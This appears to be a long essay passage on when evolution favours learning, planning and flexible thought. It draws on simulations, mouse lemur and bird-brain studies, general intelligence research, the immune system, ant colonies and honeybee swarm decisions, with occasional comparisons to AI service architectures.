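The table counts harm from bad cues only for the learner. Often they would harm both, since an instinct also needs a cue to trigger it. If every animal misread its situation 30% of the time, the fixed set would lose 35 in total and the learner 25. A tolerant design that ignored cues would do better than both if it lost, say, 22. Poor information can therefore make learning the worse option even where breadth has made a repertoire of fixed responses too burdensome.

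Turner and colleagues analyse a version of this last contest. Their example is a jellyfish that could evolve to sense predators, competing with one that swims briskly all the time and so needs no information. The sensing jellyfish saves energy when no predator is near, but it may miss one that is. Write *a* for the benefit of correctly staying calm and *b* for the harm of a missed predator, each weighted by how often that situation arises. If *F* is the rate of false alarms and *M* the rate of misses, sensing spreads when

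*a*(1 − *F*) − *bM* > cost of the sensor

In one illustrative setting, *a* is about 5 and *b* is 10. A jellyfish with 30% false alarms and 10% misses then gains 2.5 from its sensor, more than the 1.8 it gives up to have one. With a cruder sensor and 30% misses, the gain falls to 0.5 but the jellyfish still gives up about 1.05, so one that ignores information does better. A suitable bias can partly make up for a poor sensor, as when a jumpy animal flees at the faintest touch. The outcome also depends on a population's history. If predators become deadlier, a population with crude senses may lose them, while one that already makes few errors may evolve better ones.

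The simple inequality also counts a separate burden for every fixed response, which overstates the total burden on the animal when one rule covers many situations. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) found such a rule in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*. They evolved small self-copying computer programs that had to follow a winding trail of food. Numbers along the trail marked left and right turns, but their meanings changed for each new program and then stayed the same for its lifetime. On Stephens's account, these conditions favour learning.

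Most successful populations used a simpler rule. A typical program always turned the same way first and, if that took it off the trail, stepped back and tried the other direction, without remembering which one had worked. In the three environments where the start of the trail was predictable, programs from 54 of 150 runs reached the end. Of these, 42 used the step-back rule, 11 learned what the numbers meant, and one combined the step-back rule with an inherited sequence of moves for the start of the trail. Learning scored higher, typically 97–99% of the maximum against 78–84%, but its advantage over the step-back rule was often too small for it to take over.

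In a fourth environment, where the first turns were random, no program in 50 runs got past the first turn. The populations there never evolved the basic reflexes from which populations in the other environments built learning. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the turn signals partway along the trail, only 18 of 900 runs produced any ability to relearn them. Most populations may therefore never find a better method, even when one exists and selection would reward it. This is a reason to be cautious about the parallel argument that training AI on enough tasks will produce planning because planners score better.

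### How fast conditions change

Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, let several ways of coping compete in a single simulation. Their animals had to match their insulation, which could stand for a thicker coat or for huddling together, to a changing temperature. In the main runs the temperature at time *t* was

*E*(*t*) = sin(2π*t* / *LR*)

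Here *L* is the length of a life, five time steps, and *R* is the number of generations in one cycle of hot and cold. An animal lives through a whole cycle when *R* is 1 and sees almost no change when *R* is 1,000. A separate setting, *P*, controlled how well a cue such as day length predicted the coming temperature, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one.

An animal that matched the temperature perfectly without any deductions would have scored 1. Developing the ability to respond to cues lowered the score by 0.02, and each adjustment later in life lowered it by another 0.01. Each simulation followed 5,000 animals for 50,000 generations, with 100 simulations for each combination of settings.

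When the environment changed quickly and the cues were good, animals evolved to adjust their insulation throughout life. When it changed somewhat more slowly, they adjusted only once, while growing up, because later adjustments no longer gave a net benefit. With fast change and poor cues, they ignored the cues and kept a middling level of insulation. If a cycle took about three generations, so that each animal lived through only part of it, parents instead produced a random mixture of lightly and heavily insulated young. When change was very slow and hard to predict, insulation followed it through ordinary genetic evolution, with a slight lag.

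The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. In one case, lowering *P* from 0.3 to 0.2 made responding to cues disadvantageous, and most populations died out before the right mutations arose. Cues therefore needn't be very good when responding to them reduces fitness only slightly. A similar simulation, *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* (2022), found the same threshold, with some form of adjustment consistently evolving when *P* was at least 0.3 and a cycle took fewer than 100 generations. When the fitness penalties in Botero and colleagues' model were doubled, animals needed better cues before adjusting was worthwhile.

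The animals in these simulations do not learn. They inherit a rule for turning a cue into a level of insulation, so even an animal that adjusts at every step is using a fixed response. Botero and colleagues suggest that cognition may be another case of lifelong adjustment, and they cite studies linking it to intense, short-term and only moderately predictable variation. Their model does not test this, but it does show that a lineage can handle a wide range of temperatures in several ways that involve no thought.

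### When planning pays

Learning lets an animal improve on its inherited responses, but the animal may still act from habit. Planning also requires an accurate world model, enough time to use it, and a situation in which the best action keeps changing. If the best action stayed the same, the animal could work it out once and reuse it.

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. In one version, the prey considered its possible moves and the predator's replies, took the most promising step, and planned again. It could examine up to 5,000 future situations, enough to look about six moves ahead, while safety was at least 14 moves away.

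In the other version, the prey acted from habit. It chose a route with a good record from a stock of complete routes that had worked before, and followed it to the end wherever the predator went. The researchers took the initial routes from the planner's successes so that neither version started with better knowledge.

In open space, which represented mid-water, prey that planned survived more often when they could see further. But prey that relied on habit survived about as often as planners at every visual range, because nearly all the successful routes followed the edge of the grid, which an animal can memorise. Habit also worked about as well as planning in landscapes with few obstacles and in those densely packed with them.

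Planning clearly beat habit only at middling levels of clutter, where open patches lay next to closed ones. These landscapes offered several routes to safety, and the best one depended on what the predator did next. Planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator in the wrong direction. In the most varied of these landscapes, planners with restricted sight did no better than far-sighted prey using habit.

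Mugan and MacIver connect this to the time, about 380 million years ago, when vertebrates began to move onto land. Visual range increased about a hundredfold, so an animal could notice a threat while it still had time to plan. Patchy landscapes such as savanna would have made planning useful. This can't be the full explanation, since many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan. They suggest that brain size or the speed of a warm-blooded animal's nervous system may also limit planning. The work of planning grows exponentially with the number of steps, while following a habit takes the same small effort however long the route. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves and about 268 million sequences of 14.

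Even in the landscapes that favoured planning, the prey did not have to plan all the time. The researchers built a hybrid that used habit in poorly connected areas and planned when it entered or crossed well-connected ones, which offered more routes. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that planned at every step.

The comparison favoured planning somewhat. The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, which few real animals would have. The rival strategy could not respond to the predator once it had picked a route. A stronger rival, with a stored response for each combination of its own position and the predator's, might have reduced planning's advantage. The result is still useful because it identifies the feature of the task that made planning valuable. Whether planning helped depended on the shape of the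 terrain, not on the breadth of the task, since the prey had only one job throughout.

### Why every species isn't a generalist

Eating a wide range of foods may put a species at a disadvantage whether or not it thinks flexibly. The traditional explanation is a trade-off, in which whatever makes an insect better at eating one plant makes it worse at eating another, so on each plant some specialist outdoes the generalist. If that were always true, generalists would need a compensating advantage, and flexible cognition could be one.

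Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno reviewed the evolution of specialisation in 1988 and found that direct evidence for such trade-offs was less consistent than their place in theory suggested. In a 2012 review of plant-eating insects, Matthew Forister and colleagues described a shift from explanations based on simple genetic trade-offs to more complicated ones that also included the insects' behaviour and natural enemies. A caterpillar might keep to one plant because it is safer from predators there, even if it could digest several others. Family trees also showed lineages changing from specialist to generalist as well as the reverse, so specialisation is not an evolutionary dead end.

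The senses involve trade-offs too. Turner and colleagues mention that forward-facing eyes may help an animal find food while narrowing the field in which it can spot predators. They also compare mosquitoes that specialise in biting people with those that bite many kinds of animal. The specialists have adaptations for detecting human smell reliably and a strong urge to attack whenever they detect it. In these mosquitoes, a narrower way of life has gone with better sensing but less flexible use of it, so the breadth of an animal's way of life may be a poor guide to how much cognition it has unless we also consider what the cognition is for.

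## Do generalist animals think more flexibly than specialists?

Some generalist animals do think more flexibly than specialists, but the differences are smaller and less consistent than one would expect if being a generalist always required flexible thought. Biologists have looked for these differences in two main ways. Some studies give related species the same puzzles, which tests behaviour directly but usually in only a handful of species. Others compare brain sizes across hundreds of species but don't measure behaviour.

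### Two mouse lemurs in one forest

*Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel, 2021) compared two tiny primates in Kirindy Forest in western Madagascar. Both are nocturnal and forage alone, and they last shared an ancestor about nine or ten million years ago. The grey mouse lemur lives in many types of forest, including badly damaged fragments. Madame Berthe's mouse lemur, the smallest living primate, lives only in a small area of dry lowland forest.

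Their diets also differ in breadth. Ecologists often measure this with Levins's index. If an animal takes a share *p*ᵢ of its food from each of *n* types, then

*B* = 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ², and the standardised index is (*B* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The index is 0 for an animal that eats only one type of food and 1 for an animal that eats all *n* types equally. Grey mouse lemurs score 0.63 and Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs 0.12. The two species eat much the same foods in different proportions. *Are generalists more innovative than specialists?* (Henke-von der Malsburg and Fichtel, 2018) reports that sugary secretions from insect larvae make up 82% of the specialist's diet and about 60% of the generalist's.

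The researchers caught 120 grey mouse lemurs and 34 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs and kept them for a few nights at a time. They ran 1,104 tests of twelve kinds, two measuring personality and ten measuring cognition, with banana as the reward.

| Test | What the animal had to do | Which species did better |
|---|---|---|
| Box with six wells | Open the lids within 20 minutes | Generalist |
| Box with five lids blocked | Keep trying | Generalist persisted more |
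| Plus-shaped maze | Learn which arm led to food | Generalist |
| Visual discrimination | Learn which shape marked the food | Specialist |
| Visual reversal | Relearn when a different shape marked it | Specialist |
| Spatial discrimination | Ignore the shapes and learn the right position | Specialist improved faster |
| Spatial reversal | Relearn when the position changed | Mixed |
| Transparent cylinder | Reach around the clear wall, not into it | No difference |
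| One string | Pull it to get food | No difference |
| Two strings | Pull the one with food attached | No difference |

The species differed on 13 of 21 measures, with six differences clearly favouring the generalist and six the specialist. Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues emphasise the generalist's advantage with new problems. The results support that, but they also support a less flattering description of generalists as slower learners who keep trying.

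The reversal tests matter most here because psychologists often use them to measure flexibility. An animal learned one rule until it chose correctly in 24 of 30 trials, and then the rule changed. The researchers measured how many trials it took to learn the new rule. They also calculated a transfer index, which is performance just after the change divided by performance just before it. An animal that went from 80% correct to 40% would score 0.5.

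When the rewarded shape changed, the specialist learned the new rule in fewer trials, though the transfer index showed no difference between the species. When the rewarded position changed, the generalist adjusted better at first, as measured by the transfer index, but the specialist's errors fell faster over later sessions, and neither species reached the required standard sooner. These results come from far fewer animals than the headline numbers, with only 26 lemurs across both species in the analysis that related the two measures in the final reversal.

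The researchers also checked whether animals that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. They found no sign of a general factor like this, either across the two species or within each one. But only 20 grey and nine Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs completed every test, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest one.

Henke-von der Malsburg and Fichtel's earlier experiment with the same two species gave a different result for innovation. They tested 36 generalists and 18 specialists on a box that opened in three ways. The first two were new problems, and the species solved them equally well. The third required a new solution to a problem the animals already knew, and the specialists were more efficient. The researchers, who had predicted that the generalists would do better, suggest that the specialists were better at holding back a response that no longer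 worked.

Even a perfect experiment on these lemurs would compare only two species, which differ in body size, range and winter habits as well as in how specialized they are. Testing more individuals can't show which of these differences matters. The tests also didn't require much planning. An animal could solve the box by trying things until a lid moved.

### Other pairs of species

In 2020, the same three researchers had reviewed 25 studies, each testing at least two related species. Habitat generalists did better in 14 comparisons and habitat specialists in four. Diet generalists did better in 13 and diet specialists in eight.

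A sign test shows how surprising such a split would be if neither kind of species had an advantage. Each comparison then works like the toss of a coin, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to four, in either direction, is

2 × [C(18,14) + C(18,15) + … + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.031

where C(18,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 comparisons out of 18. The same calculation for diet gives 0.383, so a split like 13 to eight would be quite ordinary. Breadth of habitat seems to go with better performance, while breadth of diet may not.

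The habitat result is fragile, though, because one more comparison in favour of a specialist would raise the p-value to 0.064, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The reviewers acknowledge that journals may have been less likely to publish studies that found no difference, and a few missing studies could change the conclusion.

Individual cases suggest that a habitat's layout may matter as much as the number of habitats a species uses. Two bat species that hunt in complicated surroundings learned a discrimination task faster than a species that hunts over open water, and adapted better when the rewards changed. Gobies from rock pools learned routes better than gobies from flat sandy shores. Both results resemble Mugan and MacIver's finding that planning helps in some terrains and not in others. But three species of striped mouse from habitats of different complexity did equally well on spatial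 learning.

Specialists sometimes outperform generalists because they have an efficient routine for their own way of life. In a test with several feeding platforms, fat-tailed dwarf lemurs, which specialise in fruit, found better routes than grey mouse lemurs. The dwarf lemurs chose where to go next using simple rules, which work well for finding fruit because it stays in one place.

### Bird brains

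Birds allow much larger comparisons. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) estimated brain size in 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot and measuring the shot's volume. They used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth in each species' range varied within a year and from one year to the next.

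Among birds that stay in one region all year, species in more variable places had larger brains for their body size. This supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which proposes that large brains evolved because they help animals adjust their behaviour when conditions change. The link held after accounting for breadth of diet, social life and several other factors. Species with broader diets also tended to have larger brains.

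Environmental variation accounted for only 4% of the variation in brain size. That figure understates the effect, because body size explains most of the difference between a wren's brain and an eagle's, leaving little for other factors to explain. In owls, environmental variation accounted for 44%. Grouse and their relatives went against the trend, and some of them live through hard winters on poor food such as conifer needles.

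Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, analysed 1,886 species, partly using earlier brain measurements by Sayol's group. They removed each factor from their statistical model and checked how the fit changed, adjusting for the model's complexity. They counted a change of more than two points as important. Removing how a bird gets its food worsened the fit by 15.3 points, while removing what it eats improved the fit by 4.6.

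Birds that pick food off leaves and bark had relatively large brains, and birds that catch insects while flying had smaller ones. Birds with several ways of foraging had slightly larger brains than birds that dart out from a perch after insects, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Diet generalists had no clear advantage over birds that eat aquatic animals, the model's baseline group. Even foraging method explained only about 1.3% of the variation in relative brain size.

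These results don't flatly contradict the link that Sayol and colleagues found with broad diets. Hardie and Cooney mostly sorted birds by their main type of food, with generalists as one category, which is a crude measure of breadth. Their results also varied widely between groups of birds. Diet mattered in some groups, but in three of the 13 they examined separately, including ducks and geese, none of the factors they tested had a detectable effect.

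Hardie and Cooney suggest that brain size may have more to do with how hard an animal's food is to handle than with how many foods it eats. They cite work by Sarah Overington and colleagues, who divided reports of new bird behavior into eating a new food and using a new technique. Larger-brained birds invented more techniques but did not try more new foods. A bird with a varied diet may simply come across more new things to eat. A gull that eats a dropped chip, for example, has broadened its diet without solving much of a problem. Simon Ducatez and colleagues raise the same issue in the title of a 2015 paper on generalist birds, asking whether the birds' innovations reflect technical intelligence or just the addition of new foods.

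All of this uses brain size as a stand-in for cognition. That has some experimental support, since guppies bred for larger brains learned a number task better than guppies bred for smaller ones. Across primates, absolute brain size and breadth of diet best predicted performance on tests of self-control, which is some of the better evidence that breadth and flexible thought go together. But in the studies the 2020 review covered, the larger-brained species did better in nine comparisons and the smaller-brained species in eight.

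The connection is weak partly because different parts of the brain do different jobs. Birds that hide food have a relatively large hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, without having larger brains overall. Bowerbirds that build more complicated bowers have a larger cerebellum, which helps control movement. Total brain volume may therefore not reveal a change in one region, and a larger brain may reflect better motor control rather than better reasoning.

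### One ability or many?

If flexibility is a single ability that helps with almost any problem, a generalist should do better than a specialist on most tests. If it is a collection of special abilities, a generalist might instead have a larger set of them, rather like Drexler's collection of services.

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) use the term "modules" for special abilities that each evolved to solve one recurring problem and don't transfer to others. A digging wasp, for example, measures its burrow in a fixed series of steps and starts again from the beginning if interrupted. Burkart and colleagues expect evolution to favour modules for problems that stay predictable across generations and general intelligence for unpredictable ones, much as in Stephens's model of learning.

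Their main evidence for general intelligence in animals comes from differences between individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern statisticians summarise with a general factor, *g*. To look for it in mice, researchers give each animal several tasks, such as mazes and smell discrimination, and calculate how much of the variation in results a single combined score can account for. In most of these studies, it accounts for 30–40%.

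That can sound like more than it is. If *k* tests all correlate with one another by the same amount *r*, the first component captures a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The first component would explain 17% of the variance even if the six tests were completely unrelated, and correlations of only 0.2 are enough to raise that to 33%. The first component alone is therefore modest evidence for a general ability. Burkart and colleagues have better evidence from mice. Mice with higher *g* scores also found more efficient ways to search a complex maze, and training the animals' working memory raised their *g*. Fear, stress and physical ability did not account for the pattern.

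The main objection in Arden and Zietsch (2017) is the paper's title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Something other than intelligence could raise all of an animal's scores. For instance, a hungry animal might try harder on every task that offers food. The controls in the mouse studies address part of this objection, but few studies of other animals have controlled for such factors as carefully.

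Results outside rodents are mixed. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) warns that methods for compressing many scores into one can mislead when misapplied, but still reports significantly positive correlations between tests in all four mammal species examined and in five of seven bird species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) also reports a general pattern, using a set of tests designed to make pigeons easier to compare with people and other primates.

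In the corvid study *Waiting for a better possibility*, one component captured 93.4% of the variation across five tasks. By the formula above, the tasks would have to correlate with each other at about 0.92. In people, a single factor captures only about half of the variation, so relying on this figure would be unwise until someone repeats the experiment.

By contrast, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports weak correlations, some of them negative, between four abilities in pheasants. The first component captured 35% of the variation, close to the mouse figures, but it would capture 25% even if the four tests were unrelated. Birds that scored higher on it tended to be worse at visual discrimination and better at the other three tests. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, three tasks grouped together and a fourth did not group with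 them. *A Modular Mind?* describes earlier work in which a single factor could not account for differences between individual chimpanzees.

Noisy tests may explain some of the failures to find a general factor. Repeatability measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between individuals. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, found values of only 0.15 to 0.28 across 25 species. If two tests have repeatabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, then roughly

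observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

Two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only 0.2 if each had a repeatability of 0.2. A study of 30 animals would often miss a correlation that small, so the failure to find a general factor in the lemurs is weak evidence that they lack one.

A clear *g* would not settle the matter either, because it describes differences between individuals of one species. Mice could all have the same dozens of modules and still vary in a general ability on top of them. Burkart and colleagues think most vertebrate minds contain a mixture. They also point out that a skill can become automatic with practice, as arithmetic does in people, and then look like an instinct. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the skill varies between individuals and populations with different experience.

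Researchers also disagree about why general intelligence evolved. Burkart and colleagues emphasise learning from others, which helps young animals pick up useful skills with fewer harmful mistakes. Two critics responded that octopuses use tools and play although most are solitary and short-lived, and argued that unpredictable surroundings could favour general intelligence directly. Neither explanation gives breadth the central role, since an animal with a narrow diet could still have plenty to learn from its mother or live in a very unpredictable place.

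### Tests that disagree about flexibility

Some researchers use "flexibility" to mean relearning after a rule changes, while others use it to mean solving a new problem or holding back an obvious but useless response. An animal can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Persistence explains part of the conflict. It helps an animal open a difficult box, since a later attempt may work. But it hurts in reversal learning, where the rewarded shape changes and a persistent animal keeps choosing the old one. In grey squirrels, persistence predicted success at a puzzle, but how often they switched tactics did not. Several bird studies found that good problem-solvers were worse at reversal learning, and others found no relationship. Orangutans are the best of the four great apes at reaching around a barrier but the worst at a puzzle that requires one new solution after another.

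The mouse lemurs fit this pattern well. The persistent generalist opened more wells, while the less persistent specialist learned a new visual rule faster. Whether the generalist counts as more flexible therefore depends largely on the test. Within each test, the animals' innovation scores were not clearly related to their transfer scores, so averaging the two would not better measure one underlying ability.

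Small samples make all these comparisons harder to trust. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues re-examined 28 published meta-analyses of animal learning, memory and decision-making. After correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, they found that the average individual study had only a 9% chance of detecting the effect it tested for. When such a study does find a significant effect, chance has usually inflated it. Mizuno and colleagues estimate that significant results exaggerated the true effect almost eightfold on average, and that about one in ten pointed in the wrong direction.

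Even when studies were combined, 18 of the 31 average effects that had been statistically significant lost their significance after the correction. These figures cover the whole field, and comparisons of generalists with specialists could be more or less reliable than average. But they are a good reason not to put much weight on a single pair of species, or on a count of wins and losses like the one in the 2020 review.

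### Which came first?

Related species resemble one another because they inherited many of the same traits. If one large-brained ancestor with broad habits gave rise to 50 similar species, they would look like 50 cases of breadth and large brains going together, although the combination might have evolved only once. Hardie and Cooney measured how closely relative brain size follows the family tree and got 0.87, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means about as closely as one would expect if brain size had drifted at random along the branches. Both bird studies used methods that correct for shared ancestry, so it probably doesn't explain their findings on its own.

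Those corrections don't show which trait caused the other. A varied way of life might favour flexible thought, or flexible animals might be better at moving into new habitats and taking up new foods. Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues cite evidence that more innovative and flexible species colonise new places more successfully. The grey mouse lemur seems to have spread along Madagascar's west coast fairly easily, perhaps because it was already good at finding its way around and getting at unfamiliar food.

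Sayol and colleagues reconstructed the evolution of birds' brain sizes to work out whether large brains came before or after the move to more seasonal regions. In the best-fitting model, lineages evolved towards larger brains after they left the tropics for these regions. But the researchers could not rule out that the birds' ancestors already had large brains when they arrived. Both could have happened, with harsh winters keeping out small-brained species and favouring larger brains among the birds that settled.

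The difference could also come from experience within a lifetime. The lemurs were wild, and a grey mouse lemur that has spent its life trying varied foods has had more practice with unfamiliar objects. If the difference disappeared in young animals of both species raised in the same conditions, evolution would not be needed to explain it.

If flexibility came before breadth, generalists may think more flexibly even though breadth didn't select for flexibility. A selection experiment like Dunlap's with fruit flies could test whether breadth does select for it. Researchers could raise some populations on two foods and others on twenty, keep the cues equally reliable for both groups, and see after many generations whether the flies with twenty foods had become better learners.

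## Which living things break the link between breadth and flexible thought?

Grouse, ant colonies and the immune system cope with widely varying conditions without much flexible thought by any one bird, ant or cell. Conversely, some spiders can pick a route in advance and some food-hiding birds can remember thousands of hiding places, though both lead narrower lives.

### Two ways for a bird to survive winter

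In Sayol and colleagues' study, grouse had small brains in places where most birds had large ones. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, asked whether such birds were just noise in the data. They used data from 2,062 species to estimate the expected brain size at each body size. Then they compared 1,280 non-migratory species across six climate zones, from warm and steady to cold and unpredictable. For each zone, they drew 10,000 random samples of species to see what chance alone would produce.

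In most zones, relative brain size followed an ordinary bell curve. In the coldest and most variable places, large and small brains were both more common than expected by chance, and medium ones were almost absent. Migratory birds that breed in the same places showed no such split, which suggests that winter causes it.

Many of the large-brained birds get through winter by hiding food, foraging in groups or switching methods. The small-brained ones eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow but take a large gut to digest. They also have large bodies, which help them withstand cold and hunger, and they raise many young to make up for deaths. Brains and guts both use a lot of energy, so few birds could support both a large brain and a large gut. A medium brain may be the worst, because it is too small to solve the problems of winter but uses too much energy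 for the bird to rely on a large gut, a large body and many young instead.

This is better evidence about variable surroundings than about breadth, because a grouse tolerates a wide range of weather but has a narrow winter diet. The evidence on diet is also a little fragile. Under a simpler measure of relative brain size, the limit on how much of this fibrous food large-brained birds eat narrowly missed statistical significance. The random samples also treated every species as independent, but grouse are close relatives, so the small-brained group may represent only a few evolutionary events.

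Fristoe and Botero also cite earlier work in which large-brained groups of birds evolved in fairly stable places and later moved to variable ones. Sayol and colleagues' best-fitting model had the opposite order, so it remains unclear whether large brains or the move to variable places came first.

### How the immune system meets something new

The adaptive immune system, the part that learns from infections, can fight a virus that no human has ever met. It makes an enormous variety of cells in advance and multiplies the few that happen to work. The Australian immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed this explanation, clonal selection, in 1957.

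B cells, which make antibodies, show the process. Each developing B cell builds its receptor by joining gene segments at random. In people, one half of the receptor uses three segments, chosen from roughly 40, 23 and 6 alternatives, which gives about 5,520 versions. The other half has about 320 versions, so there are nearly 1.8 million combinations. Random additions and deletions where the segments join raise the number far higher. The body then eliminates or disables many of the cells whose receptors bind strongly to its own molecules.

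When a virus arrives, the few cells that can bind it multiply, usually with help from other immune cells. Their descendants' antibody genes mutate very quickly, and the cells that bind the virus better get more help to survive. Repeated rounds produce better antibodies within weeks. Some of the successful cells remain for years, which makes the next response faster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a random receptor has one chance in a million of binding a particular virus. With *N* different receptors, the chance that at least one will bind is

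1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

If each receptor has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is about 63% with a million receptors and over 99.99% with ten million. Any one cell's receptor is very unlikely to work, but the body makes so many that one nearly always does.

No cell predicts what the virus will do or compares possible responses. The immune system resembles the creatures in Dennett's scheme that try actions and repeat the ones that worked, except that its trials take place among cells inside one body. But a first response often takes a week or more, and some infections kill sooner. Inherited machinery, such as receptors that detect molecules common in microbes, also largely determines what matters. When that machinery gets it wrong, the same process produces an efficient attack on pollen or on the patient's own joints. The immune system can therefore handle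 unforeseen targets, but only within one job that evolution has already defined.

### Ant colonies without managers

An ant colony builds a nest, raises young, gathers food and fights off enemies, although each worker follows fairly simple rules. People often say its workers are specialists who divide the labour, which would make the colony the closest match in nature to a collection of narrow services.

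Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, argues that this description is mostly wrong. In about 276 of the 326 ant genera, workers doing different jobs have similar bodies. Individuals also change jobs when conditions change or other workers are missing. Even where workers vary in size, the match between body and job is loose. In one leafcutter colony, medium-sized ants cut tough leaves fastest, and the largest and smallest ants were about equally slow. But when the colony was undisturbed, the largest ants sometimes did this job and the smallest never did. A study of 11 colonies of another kind of ant found no relation between how much an individual specialised and how efficiently it worked.

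Harvester ant colonies can assign work without a manager. An ant waiting inside the nest is more likely to go out if it often touches antennae with foragers bringing back food. Each forager searches until it finds a seed, so the ants come home sooner when seeds are plentiful. If 100 ants are out and trips shorten from 20 minutes to ten, the number returning each minute rises from five to ten, and more ants leave the nest. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) models this process, in which no ant needs to know how much food there is.

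A colony keeps working when workers die because others can replace them. Gordon compares this to a restaurant where the janitor could cook if the chefs didn't turn up. On this account, a colony covers many tasks with interchangeable generalists, each with a small set of stored responses.

Specialisation does seem to increase with colony size. In older, larger harvester ant colonies, separate groups of workers forage and maintain the nest as long as conditions stay the same. In *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024) also found that species with larger colonies tended to evolve a greater number of physically distinct worker types. Gordon's point still holds for most ants, which have only one physical type of worker.

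### Do larger colonies have simpler workers?

If a colony can be clever without clever workers, workers in larger colonies might have smaller brains. The social brain hypothesis predicts the opposite, because living with more companions could demand more thought.

Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, tested this in 11 species with similar diets and habitats. They weighed workers' brains and measured how much energy the living tissue used. Species with larger colonies had heavier brains, but only because their workers had larger bodies. Relative to body mass, neither brain size nor the whole brain's energy use was clearly related to colony size. Body size mattered much more, with the brain accounting for 38% of a resting ant's energy use in the species with the smallest workers and 6% in those with the largest.

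Eleven species is a small sample, and results from other insects conflict. Perl and colleagues cite work linking larger colonies to relatively larger brains in some ants, but also linking social complexity to smaller brains in fungus-growing ants and smaller learning centres in wasps. The orchid bee study *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* gives a possible reason. As bees become more social, the learning centres of their brains may grow until an advanced division of labour narrows what each bee has to do. Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012), in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, add that some of the most impressive social behaviour may need only minor changes to an insect's neural circuits.

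There is better evidence that large colonies put less material into each worker's armour. *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025) used X-ray scans of 507 species to measure the exoskeleton, which takes a lot of nitrogen to build. It made up between 6.6% and 35% of a worker's volume. Species with larger colonies had thinner armour for their size, and colony size explained more of the differences than diet or climate did. Thin armour may let a colony raise more workers, while a large colony can defend itself collectively and replace its losses. Models in which thinner armour led to larger colonies fitted slightly better than the reverse, but the difference was too small to establish which led to the other.

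### How a swarm chooses a nest

A honeybee colony reproduces by splitting. The queen leaves with up to 10,000 workers, which cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. In a 2006 American Scientist article, Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described how the scouts choose one.

A scout that finds a suitable hole returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate direction and distance. Better sites get longer dances. The scout then revisits the site and dances again, each time with about 15 fewer circuits. A first dance of 90 circuits therefore leads to 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits in total, while a first dance of 30 leads to only 45. In general, a first dance of *D* circuits produces a total of about

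*D*²/30 + *D*/2

so doubling the first dance more than doubles the advertising. In the example above, a first dance three times as long brings seven times as much. Bees that follow a dance inspect the site for themselves before dancing for it, which keeps one scout's mistake from spreading.

A swarm decides when about 15 scouts are at one site together. These scouts return and signal the others to warm up their flight muscles. Researchers delayed this quorum by spreading the scouts across five identical boxes at one place. Swarms then took 442 minutes to leave on average, compared with 196 minutes for a single box. In another experiment, swarms could choose between four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, which suits a colony much better. They chose the large box in four out of five trials, although scouts never found it first.

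According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, most bees never visit any site, and most scouts visit only one. The swarm compares the options, though hardly any individual bee does. No bee does the job that a coordinator would do in Drexler's collection of services.

A swarm could still deadlock between two equally good sites. Seeley (2011) found that scouts interrupt dancers with a stop signal, a brief vibration that they usually deliver with a head-butt. When two swarms had to choose between identical boxes, dancers received 213 of these signals from supporters of the other box and only 24 from supporters of their own.

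A model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* helps to explain why this works. For a swarm with two equally good sites, write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the shares of scouts committed to each and *x*ᵤ for the uncommitted share. Then

d*x*₁/d*t* = γ*x*ᵤ − α*x*₁ + ρ*x*ᵤ*x*₁ − β*x*₁*x*₂

The four terms stand for scouts discovering the site, abandoning it, joining because of a dance, and giving up because of stop signals. The equation for *x*₂ has the same form, and subtracting it gives

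d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = (ρ*x*ᵤ − α)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

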